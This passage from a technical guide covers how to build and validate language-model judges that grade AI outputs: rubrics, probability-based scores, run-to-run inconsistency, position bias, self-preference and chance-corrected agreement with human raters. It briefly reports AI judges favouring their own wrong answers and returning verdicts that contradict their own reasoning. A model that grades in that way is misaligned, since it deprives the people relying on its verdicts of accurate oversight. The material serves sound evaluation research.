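If the prompt left out "or implies", the first reply would pass, although it makes the mistake the shop wants to catch. If the rule were "PASS if the reply gives the correct refund period", the reply with the link would fail, along with every reply that had no reason to mention a period. The prompt doesn't cover "about a month", so the model's verdict on that phrase may change from one run to the next. The team should decide how to grade it and add a sentence to the prompt.

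To evaluate the first reply, the judge may also need to see the order lookup. If the customer asks only whether they can return the kettle, and the assistant finds the purchase date by looking up the order, neither message mentions 45 days.

All this assumes that the judge applies the wording of its criteria, which some judges don't. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical grading criteria while keeping the conversation and the answer the same. The verdict should have flipped every time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older judge, flipped its verdict on 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the answer instead, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of pairs. Another language model wrote the reversals, so some may not have been true opposites, and a larger judge may do much better.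 The shop could run the same test by changing 30 days to 60 in the policy and checking that the judge now passes replies that promise 60 days and fails those that promise 30.

### The reference answer does most of the work

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges with parts of their rubrics removed. Removing the detailed criteria and level descriptions but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer moved every judge's grades further from the judges' consensus under the full rubric, though less so for models that reasoned for longer. Without the official answer, a judge has to work out the answer itself, so its own ability starts to matter.

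*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) used language model judges to rate how well agents had reprocessed neuroscience data. Without a reference solution, the judges' ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with a human evaluator's, compared with 0.607 between two humans.

Judges don't reliably signal when they lack the information they need. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three judges found hallucinations in general answers with no reference. The judges matched the human labels 53.5% to 56% of the time, while guessing would have matched about half the time. Yet on average they gave their verdicts a probability above 0.9.

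### From written reasoning to a stored score

The shop's prompt puts the explanation before the verdict so that the verdict can draw on the reasoning in it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an explanation written after the verdict could be used to justify it but not to change it.

A judge can reason correctly and still return the wrong verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested judges on criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. One criterion passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the reply broke the rule, but set "criteria_met", the only field the program reads, to true. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, so the reason for its error is unknown.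 A safer method is to ask the judge whether the reply contains follow-up questions and have code turn "yes" into a failure.

The verdict must also be in a form the program can read. Most providers let developers restrict a model's output to a fixed structure, but Han and Kim found that one documented setting for Google's batch service had no effect. None of 20 test outputs followed the required structure with that setting, but all 20 did with a different one. After they fixed this, only 27 of 129,770 outputs remained unreadable. A team still has to decide what to do with unreadable verdicts, because a program that treats them as passes will hide failures.

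### Reading a score from probabilities

Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can use those probabilities instead of the generated text.

Suppose the shop asks a judge to rate how clearly two replies explain the refund policy, from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Probability for reply A | Probability for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
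| 3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

If the model writes its most likely rating, both replies get a 4. The expected score multiplies each rating r by its probability P(r) and adds the results:

expected score = Σ r × P(r)

Reply A: (1 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.08) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.45) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.63

Reply B: (1 × 0.00) + (2 × 0.02) + (3 × 0.08) + (4 × 0.50) + (5 × 0.40) = 4.28

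Two outputs can receive the same written rating but different expected scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking the most likely rating gives quite different sets of probabilities the same score.

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), the judge's prompt ends by asking for a single digit. The program takes the probabilities of the tokens 1 to 5 at the point where the answer would begin, rescales them to add up to 1 and calculates the expected score, without generating any text. Narayanan confirmed that each digit was a single token and that the five digits together always had at least 99.97% of the probability, so the rescaling changed almost nothing.

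The expected score seems to be more accurate than the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two in 120 settings, and the expected score was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, using the expected score raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. The two answers' most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72% of those.

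A yes/no judge works the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The shop could do this with FAIL and PASS, then flag every reply whose probability of FAIL exceeds 0.2. Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. The shop couldn't make this adjustment if the judge returned only PASS or FAIL.

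Written reasoning reduces this advantage. Once a model has written an argument for a rating, it puts most of the probability on that rating. Wang and colleagues found that judges using the expected score did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. The models they tested are now old, and the finding probably doesn't extend to problems that a judge has to work through. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with TypeSafe's JEV, which returns probabilities and writes no text. JEV was about as accurate when the verdict was plain from the text, but scored 14 points lower on maths and 28 points lower on logic puzzles.

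Reading probabilities can also go wrong without producing an error message. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a judge with a scale of 0 to 100 and found that the model wrote scores one digit at a time. A program reading only the first token would have recorded 85 as 8. Some services return only some of the probabilities, such as those for the 20 most likely tokens. An average can also hide a split, since a judge that gives 1 and 5 equal probability gets the same 3 as one that puts all its probability on 3.

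### What each format can measure

| Format | Example question | Measures | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one output | How clear is this reply, from 1 to 5? | Quality on a fixed scale | Small differences, if the levels are vague |
| Choose between two | Which reply is better? | Which version to prefer | Whether either is acceptable |
| Tick off a rubric | Does the reply give the deadline? | Which requirements it meets | Anything not on the list |
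| Check each claim | Does the policy support this sentence? | Invented or contradicted facts | Omissions, and errors in the source |

Asking a judge to choose the better of two replies suits a team deciding between two prompts. It can't show whether a system is good enough to release, because the better reply may still contain an error, such as the wrong refund period. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) makes the related point that a comparison doesn't give each answer a value independent of the others, as a verdict on a single answer does. The order of the two replies can also affect the choice, so careful teams run both orders. The comparison prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists several criteria and tells the judge to weigh the ones that matter, which leaves the model to decide how much each one counts.

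A judge can apply a rubric all at once or one item at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does both. To select among several answers, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives each answer a single score from 0 to 100. For the final test, a grader scores each item separately from 0 to 10, and a program combines the scores using fixed weights. Scoring items separately makes it easier to see why an answer lost marks, and stops the judge's overall impression of the answer from affecting every item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that separate calls cost less than twice as much as one call for the whole rubric, even though they required many more requests.

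Combining items into one score can hide a serious failure. A reply that meets nine of ten equally weighted requirements scores 90%, even if the one it fails is the refund period. The shop can keep such a reply from passing by making that item a condition for passing.

A judge checks claims by splitting the reply into separate statements, comparing each with the source and combining the results. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) counts a news summary as supported only if every sentence is. This rule makes it harder for long texts to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of fully accurate replies with 20 claims (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33).

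### Prompted models and small trained judges

The simplest judge is a general model with a prompt. A team can change what the judge checks by editing a sentence, but it pays for a large model to read the whole prompt every time. Li and colleagues measured the cost and response time of several judges on the same 120 items. The judges returned a verdict and probabilities without a written explanation.

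| Judge | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.04 | 0.15 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | 3.14 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 2.28 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 1.74 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 seconds |

At these prices, checking 100,000 answers a day for one criterion would cost about $4 a day with JEV and $1,200 with GPT-6 Astra. Actual costs depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.1 cost $1.95 per 1,000 verdicts in the same measurements, but *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates about $14 for that model. The judge in that paper reads around 3,000 tokens of a support case and writes 400 tokens covering eight criteria.

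Small trained judges avoid most of this computation. Paramasivam and Rajkumar's RubriX starts from a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It converts the reply and each level of the rubric into lists of numbers, then calculates a probability for each level from how closely the reply matches it, without writing any text. It processes the rubric only once, so each verdict takes about 28 milliseconds however long the level descriptions are. An ordinary prompted model of the same size slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds as the descriptions grew from 10 to 3,000 tokens.

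RubriX was the most accurate judge on new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, at 75.4%, compared with 57.1% for JEV. But JEV was more accurate than RubriX on six of eight human-labelled datasets. Most of the eight came from other sources. A trained judge may therefore lose much of its advantage when a company's rubrics differ from those it was trained on.

Companies can also run such a judge themselves. *Our Own Jev* (2026) puts the computing cost of its smaller model at about $0.06 per 1,000 user sessions, compared with $6.30 for a leading general model.

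The two designs can work together. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest, 31% of 1,610 pairs, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Rao and Callison-Burch are less optimistic about accuracy, because the general models they tested repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. In their tests, combining the designs mainly saved money.

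### Panels and judges that use tools

A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same output, for example by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Han and Kim used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their 129,770 requests cost $237 at discounted batch prices and took 24 hours, a turnaround that suits overnight testing better than live monitoring.

The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the choice of models. Letting any one judge fail a reply catches more failures than requiring all judges to agree, but it also raises more false alarms. A panel corrects mistakes only when its members make different ones, and judges from different companies often make the same ones.

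The judges described so far depend on the text in their prompt, but a judge with tools can collect its own evidence. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that uses a command line, a browser and the screen to check work done on a computer. If an agent had to export a document as a PDF, the judge confirms that the file exists, opens it and compares it with the original. A judge like this could also check the airline's database for the $686 refund that the agent never issued.

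*Mind2Web 2* (2025) divides each search task into a tree of small requirements. Its judge extracts the relevant information from the answer and verifies each requirement separately.

Tools add steps and cost, and they don't always help, because a judge must be able to identify what to look for before access to files is useful. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer tasks with and without tools. GPT-5.5 did better when it could inspect the files through a coding agent than when it received everything in its prompt, but the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B did worse.

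### Writing and generating rubrics

People who know a task can write a rubric for it, but doing this for every task takes a lot of time. A language model can draft a rubric from the task alone. Given the prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model identifies the task and its constraints, outlines what a strong answer needs, lists likely failures, and then writes four to seven questions that a judge can check independently.

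Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that rubrics written this way tend to be long and generic. In an existing collection, most examples had at least seven criteria. When the researchers deleted a few criteria from each example and retrained a judge, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

Their alternative starts with two answers to the same question, one of which people preferred:

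1. A large model examines each answer and supports every finding with quotations from the instruction and the answer.
2. It compares the findings and writes a short rubric that explains the preference.
3. A model judges the pair again using the rubric. The researchers keep the rubric only if this verdict matches the human preference.

A smaller model was trained on about 3,000 examples to write contrast-driven rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4% across three benchmarks with no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a model trained without the comparison step, and 85.8% with the contrast-driven rubrics.

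In one case, a user asked for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. One answer was a short paragraph, and the other was a long, formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge chose the report and praised its depth. It chose the paragraph when it was given a generated rubric that required a complete summary and prohibited headers and bullet points the user hadn't requested.

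The first rule is sensible, but the second is debatable, since plenty of good executive summaries use bullet points. The second rule does explain why people preferred one answer to the other, and the method requires only that. Because the rubric writer sees both answers before writing the rules, it can produce rules that separate that pair but aren't real requirements of the task. A company checking a single live reply needs criteria that apply to every reply. It could still draft them by comparing replies that its staff passed with replies they failed, then ask someone who knows the policy to remove rules that only happen to separate the two groups.

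### Why more detail can raise consistency without raising validity

A detailed rubric makes judges consistent because it leaves them less to interpret, but it makes their verdicts valid only if the details match what the shop cares about. If the shop's rubric required every reply about refunds to contain the number 30, judges would agree almost perfectly but make the same mistakes as a string search.

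Han and Kim identified the parts of a rubric on which their five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them, without showing it any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the edits had no clear effect on either measure.

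According to Han and Kim, when a sentence has several reasonable readings, the editing model picks one without any information about which the experts meant, and the judges follow it. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

More detailed rubrics can improve validity. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health advice with small yes/no questions. The judge's agreement with six medical experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A separate panel had helped curate the questions, which may be why the extra detail brought the judge closer to the experts.

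The same rubric edit can also make one judge agree more with human graders and another agree less. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and three example essays to a rubric for grading student writing. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

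*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking a rubric before grading with it. Five simulated experts list the task's objectives and rate how well each criterion serves each objective, which exposes criteria that serve none. The check also adds plausible but irrelevant criteria to test whether the ratings distinguish them from the real ones. But the experts are language models playing a role, so they can miss the same requirement that the rubric's author missed. Someone at the shop still has to confirm that the refund period is 30 days from purchase.

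## Systematic errors and inconsistency in judges

A judge with a clear rubric can still be inconsistent or biased. The online shop's judge might read "You have about a month to return it" ten times and return PASS six times and FAIL four times. Nothing changed between the runs, so the differences are random. Another judge might return PASS all ten times for a reply that should fail, because the reply is long and friendly. This is bias, a repeated error in the same direction. Running a judge more often averages out random differences but doesn't remove bias.

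Researchers tell these problems apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Test | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the judge again | Nothing | Random inconsistency |
| Swap two answers | Their order | Position bias |
| Rewrite an answer without changing its content | Length, layout or wording | Sensitivity to presentation |
| Replace the judge's own answer with another model's | The author | Self-preference |

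A team can run the first three tests without human labels, because they only check whether the judge's verdict stays the same when it should. A judge that fails them is unreliable, but it could pass all three and still be wrong every time.

### Asking the same question again

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, it should always choose the most likely token, so a judge should give the same output each time it is given the same input.

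Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the task. The rate was 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though the verdicts on one task still split evenly. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so a judge would probably be more consistent on pairs with an obvious winner. The order of the answers also varied at random, so order may explain some of the changes.

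Newer judges also vary between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at a temperature of zero and counted how often two runs disagreed about the same comparison. This measure gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's. If nine out of ten runs agree, Yagubyan's measure gives 10%, while Ayyagari's gives 20% because nine of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. On a benchmark of 500 user requests, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences from the way cloud services process requests in batches, but didn't test this.

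Many of these changes cancel out over a large test set. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, its top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. But the two Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. A release gate that uses an average over hundreds of replies can therefore tolerate more random variation than a guardrail that blocks individual replies.

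Judges' scores also vary between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that in the worst case this variation made ratings almost arbitrary. In Yagubyan's tests, a single score on a 10-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average scores of the two answers tested differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, yet the judges often picked a clear winner in direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* reports contradictions in which a judge scores one answer lower but prefers it in a comparison, or prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

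### How many runs a stable verdict needs

Yagubyan treated the majority verdict across all 50 runs as the judge's settled verdict and calculated how often fewer runs would match it. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, a majority vote needed three runs to match it 90% of the time and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. On the 15 less stable tasks, a majority vote needed 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

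Simple probability explains the difference. If runs are independent and the judge chooses between two verdicts, the chance that a majority vote gives the judge's usual verdict is:

| How often one run gives the usual verdict | 3 runs | 11 runs | 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

Three runs are enough to find the most common verdict of a judge that nearly always agrees with itself, but even 51 may be too few when the judge is close to evenly split. Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 runs to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 on those. A company checking replies would usually do better to send the borderline cases to a person. The judge's most common verdict may itself be wrong, so a vote that matches it 95% of the time could be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

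### Steady judges that favour a position

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as recently as March 2026. The team ran all of them at a temperature of zero and turned off stored responses so that a repeated request would produce a new verdict. They also turned off or minimised built-in reasoning in most models that had it.

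For the consistency test, 17 of the judges compared each pair of answers three to five times, in both orders. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is chance. They also counted how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. For the bias test, all 21 judges compared pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, in both orders. A judge that ignores order should choose the first answer half the time, so the measure is:

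position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Four judges show why one measure isn't enough:

| Judge | Repeatability | Verdicts changed by swapping | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

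Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and had the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on both. A team that tested only repeatability would have picked these two as the most reliable. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen when the answers swapped places, but showed little overall preference for either position. It was also the least repeatable, so many of its changes were probably random.

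The exact size of Qwen's bias is uncertain. Taken literally, 0.192 means that the first answer won either 69% or 31% of the time. But if swapping the answers changed only 18.9% of verdicts, and every change favoured the first answer, it would have won about 59% of the time. Ties or differences between the two tests may explain the gap.

The order of the answers tends to matter more on hard questions. On JudgeBench, where each of 350 pairs has an objectively correct answer, swapping the order changed an average of 17.3% of verdicts, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled to 38%. A judge that can't tell which answer is right may be choosing by position. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder set, changing only about 2% of their verdicts.

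Judges that score one answer at a time can also be consistent but inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models that companies can run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average scores of nine people, whose own scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but correlated less with the human scores, and averaging more runs would hardly have changed that. Both judges are old, and a very weak model wrote all the answers, so newer judges may agree with people much more.

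### Why length seems to matter less than it did in 2023

Early studies often found that judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for this by correlating the difference in two answers' lengths with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero. By contrast, they say, studies from around 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length.

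They suggest that newer models are less sensitive to length, which is probably part of the explanation. The studies also measured different things. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions and existing pairs of answers, which differed in quality as well as length. Padding an answer with repetition is a more direct test, because only the length changes.

A plain correlation can miss a real length bias in several ways:

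- **Opposite preferences cancel out.** A judge might favour longer answers to requests for advice and shorter answers to factual questions.
- **Quality can hide the bias.** If the longer answers in a test happen to be worse, a fair judge will tend to choose the shorter ones. A judge that likes length will choose them less often, which can bring the correlation back to zero.
- **The preference may not follow a straight line.** A judge might reward a little extra explanation but penalise an essay.

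Tiwari removed the linear effect of length from the scores to check whether length explained the judges' disagreement with people. Llama's correlation with people fell slightly from 0.275 to 0.265, while Qwen's rose from 0.340 to 0.364. Length therefore explained little of the disagreement, although this check has some of the same limitations.

### Changing the layout and wording

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the nonprofit research organisation RAND that directly tests how presentation affects judges. The tool uses a language model to rewrite outputs that already have an expected verdict. Some rewrites reverse the right verdict, for example by making a safe reply harmful, so the judge's verdict should change. Others paraphrase the text, change its length, or alter only blank lines, spacing or indentation, so the verdict should stay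 the same. The tool also submits unchanged copies to measure random variation, and it can edit an agent's transcript to add or remove a violation.

Dev and colleagues tried four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench test responses to dangerous requests, PERSUADE is a collection of student essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks. The table shows how often each judge gave the expected verdict on each benchmark, averaged over that benchmark's tests.

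| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% (Opus 4.5) |

Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on AgentHarm because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Llama, the cheapest judge, did best or nearly best on every benchmark. But most tests used only about ten outputs, so one verdict could change a result by around ten percentage points.

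The judges made different kinds of errors on AgentHarm. Opus missed five of 16 transcripts with planted violations and wrongly flagged one of 16 good ones. Gemini missed only two but wrongly flagged four. GPT-4o and Llama each missed two and wrongly flagged one.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally hurt judges more than wording changes do, but their evidence is mixed. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score for only 37.5% of unchanged copies, so low accuracy after a layout change may not be due to the layout. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt the judges more than layout changes did. They were right on 83% of unchanged copies, 73% to 83% of copies with layout changes, and 58% of paraphrased copies.

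The size of the errors on the essays gives a better comparison. Gemini's scores were off by an average of 0.4 points on unchanged essays, 1.3 after the most damaging layout change and 1.2 after a paraphrase. Claude Sonnet's error rose from 0.9 to 1.7 after the layout change, while Llama's stayed about the same. Gemini's error also rose to 1.1 both when the essays became longer and when they became shorter. A simple length correlation could easily miss an increase in both directions, though ten essays are weak evidence for one.

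The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect its verdict. Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested smaller edits to the prompt: a few typos, extra line breaks or some synonyms.

Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Choi and colleagues use it to separate the quality of an output from the effect of the prompt. For each version of the prompt, the chance that an output scores at least k is:

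P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))]

Here θ is the output's estimated quality, βₖ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. An output keeps the same θ under every version of the prompt, so any change in α or βₖ counts as an effect of the prompt.

Choi and colleagues then set two thresholds. First, the spread in quality among outputs with the same score could differ by no more than about 10% between versions of the prompt. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

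None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. GPT-4o did best, passing six of 14 text criteria, and Qwen3-30B passed none. No judge passed any image criterion. These figures show how consistently a judge measures quality, but not how many of its verdicts a typo would change.

More detailed instructions often made judges' scores more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, its variation between prompts fell from 28% to 10% with detailed instructions, and to 1% when it also reasoned before scoring. But GPT-4o-mini's variation on the same criterion rose from 11% to 21% with detailed instructions, and to 47% when it also reasoned first. Anyone using a model as a judge should therefore retest it after improving the prompt, even if the edit looks harmless.

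### Whether judges favour their own answers

Companies often use the same model to write answers and judge them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This suggested that a judge prefers its own answers because it wrote them.

Self-preference is easy to confuse with position bias or with a real difference in quality. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of 29 tasks and calls this position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have favoured its own work. A model may also choose its own answers because they are better, as a strong model usually should when it compares them with a weaker model's. That probably wasn't the reason here, since GPT-4o, the stronger model, had written the other answers.

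One way to separate a judge's bias from the quality of an answer is to use an independent assessment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a score meant to reflect the answer's real quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares a judge's scores with an independent judge's, using a statistical model that allows for one judge being stricter than the other. Both methods depend on the independent scores being accurate.

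Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using maths, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. They compared 11 judges' answers with those of seven other models and found that strong judges favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

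Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. For example, a judge's own answer might be right in 95 of 100 pairs. If the judge chooses its own answer in all 95 of those pairs and in four of the other five, it is correct in 95 of the 99 pairs where it chose its own answer, or about 96%. But it catches only one of its own five mistakes, which are what the shop would want it to catch.

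Even the 86% doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. It may find a wrong answer convincing for the same reason it gave that answer in the first place. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities. They first measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

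self-preference = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer)

A judge that is bad at a question but does not favor its own answers should choose its own wrong answer about as often as another model's wrong answer. In a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. When Roytburg and colleagues used this comparison to re-examine earlier findings of self-preference, about half were no longer statistically significant.

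Some self-preference remained. On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed none, but the 7-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion versions favoured their own worse answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B did so by 22.9 points. The comparison may overstate the remaining self-preference, because two wrong answers may not be equally persuasive. A judge is likely to find its own mistake plausible, whether or not it recognises the writing.

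Most of these judges are now old models, and the studies mainly asked them to choose between two answers. The shop's judge checks one reply against the written policy, so it has less need to rely on knowledge from its training.

### What each remedy removes

Judging each pair of answers in both orders removes most of the effect of position. Chen and colleagues did this for every pair and recorded a tie when the two verdicts named different winners. This doubles the number of judgments, and it can leave many pairs without a reliable winner. On JudgeBench, for example, swapping the order changed 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts. Swapping also can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answer in both orders, and it doesn't apply when a judge grades a single reply.

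Repeating the judgement reduces random variation but does not remove bias. It can even make a judge less accurate. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a reply 80% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of being right, but a majority vote over 11 runs has only about a 1% chance. Setting the temperature to zero also leaves bias in place, and it doesn't remove all the randomness.

**Using a judge from another model family** stops a model from grading its own work, but both models can still make the same mistake. Tiwari's two judges came from different companies, yet their scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores.

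A new judge also brings its own errors. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, mostly because its maker or public rankings placed it higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the expected winner in all ten runs for 12 of the pairs, but every judge that compared the models picked the expected winner for only eight. On the benchmark of 500 user requests, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, partly because a length limit had cut some answers short. Repeating the tests can show which judge is more consistent, but the team needs human labels or checkable answers to find out which one is right.

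## Measuring a judge's agreement with people

Once a team has human labels, it can count how often the judge gives the same verdict as a person. This figure, called raw agreement, can be high even for a judge that catches no failures. If 5% of the online shop's replies are failures, a judge that passes every reply agrees with a careful reviewer 95% of the time.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

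Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by handing out their usual shares of passes and failures at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The reviewer passes 95% of replies and the judge passes 100%, so the expected agreement is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 0) = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, which makes kappa 0.

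Suppose another judge reads 1,000 replies, of which the reviewer failed 50. The judge fails 40 of those 50 and 30 of the 950 that the reviewer passed, so the two agree on 40 + 920 = 960 replies, or 96%. The reviewer fails 5% of replies and the judge fails 7%, so the agreement expected by chance is (0.05 × 0.07) + (0.95 × 0.93) = 0.887.

κ = (0.96 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.65

Raw agreement differs by one percentage point between the useless judge and the useful one, while kappa goes from 0 to 0.65.

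Kappa's own weakness is that it changes with the base rate. The second judge catches 80% of failures and passes about 97% of acceptable replies. At those rates, its kappa would be 0.77 if half the replies were failures and 0.31 if only 1% were. *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from the evaluation software vendor Arize, therefore advises against universal thresholds such as "0.6 is good".

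### What one coefficient leaves out

Kappa also counts a missed failure and a false alarm as the same kind of disagreement. These two judges read the same 1,000 replies:

| | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.65 |
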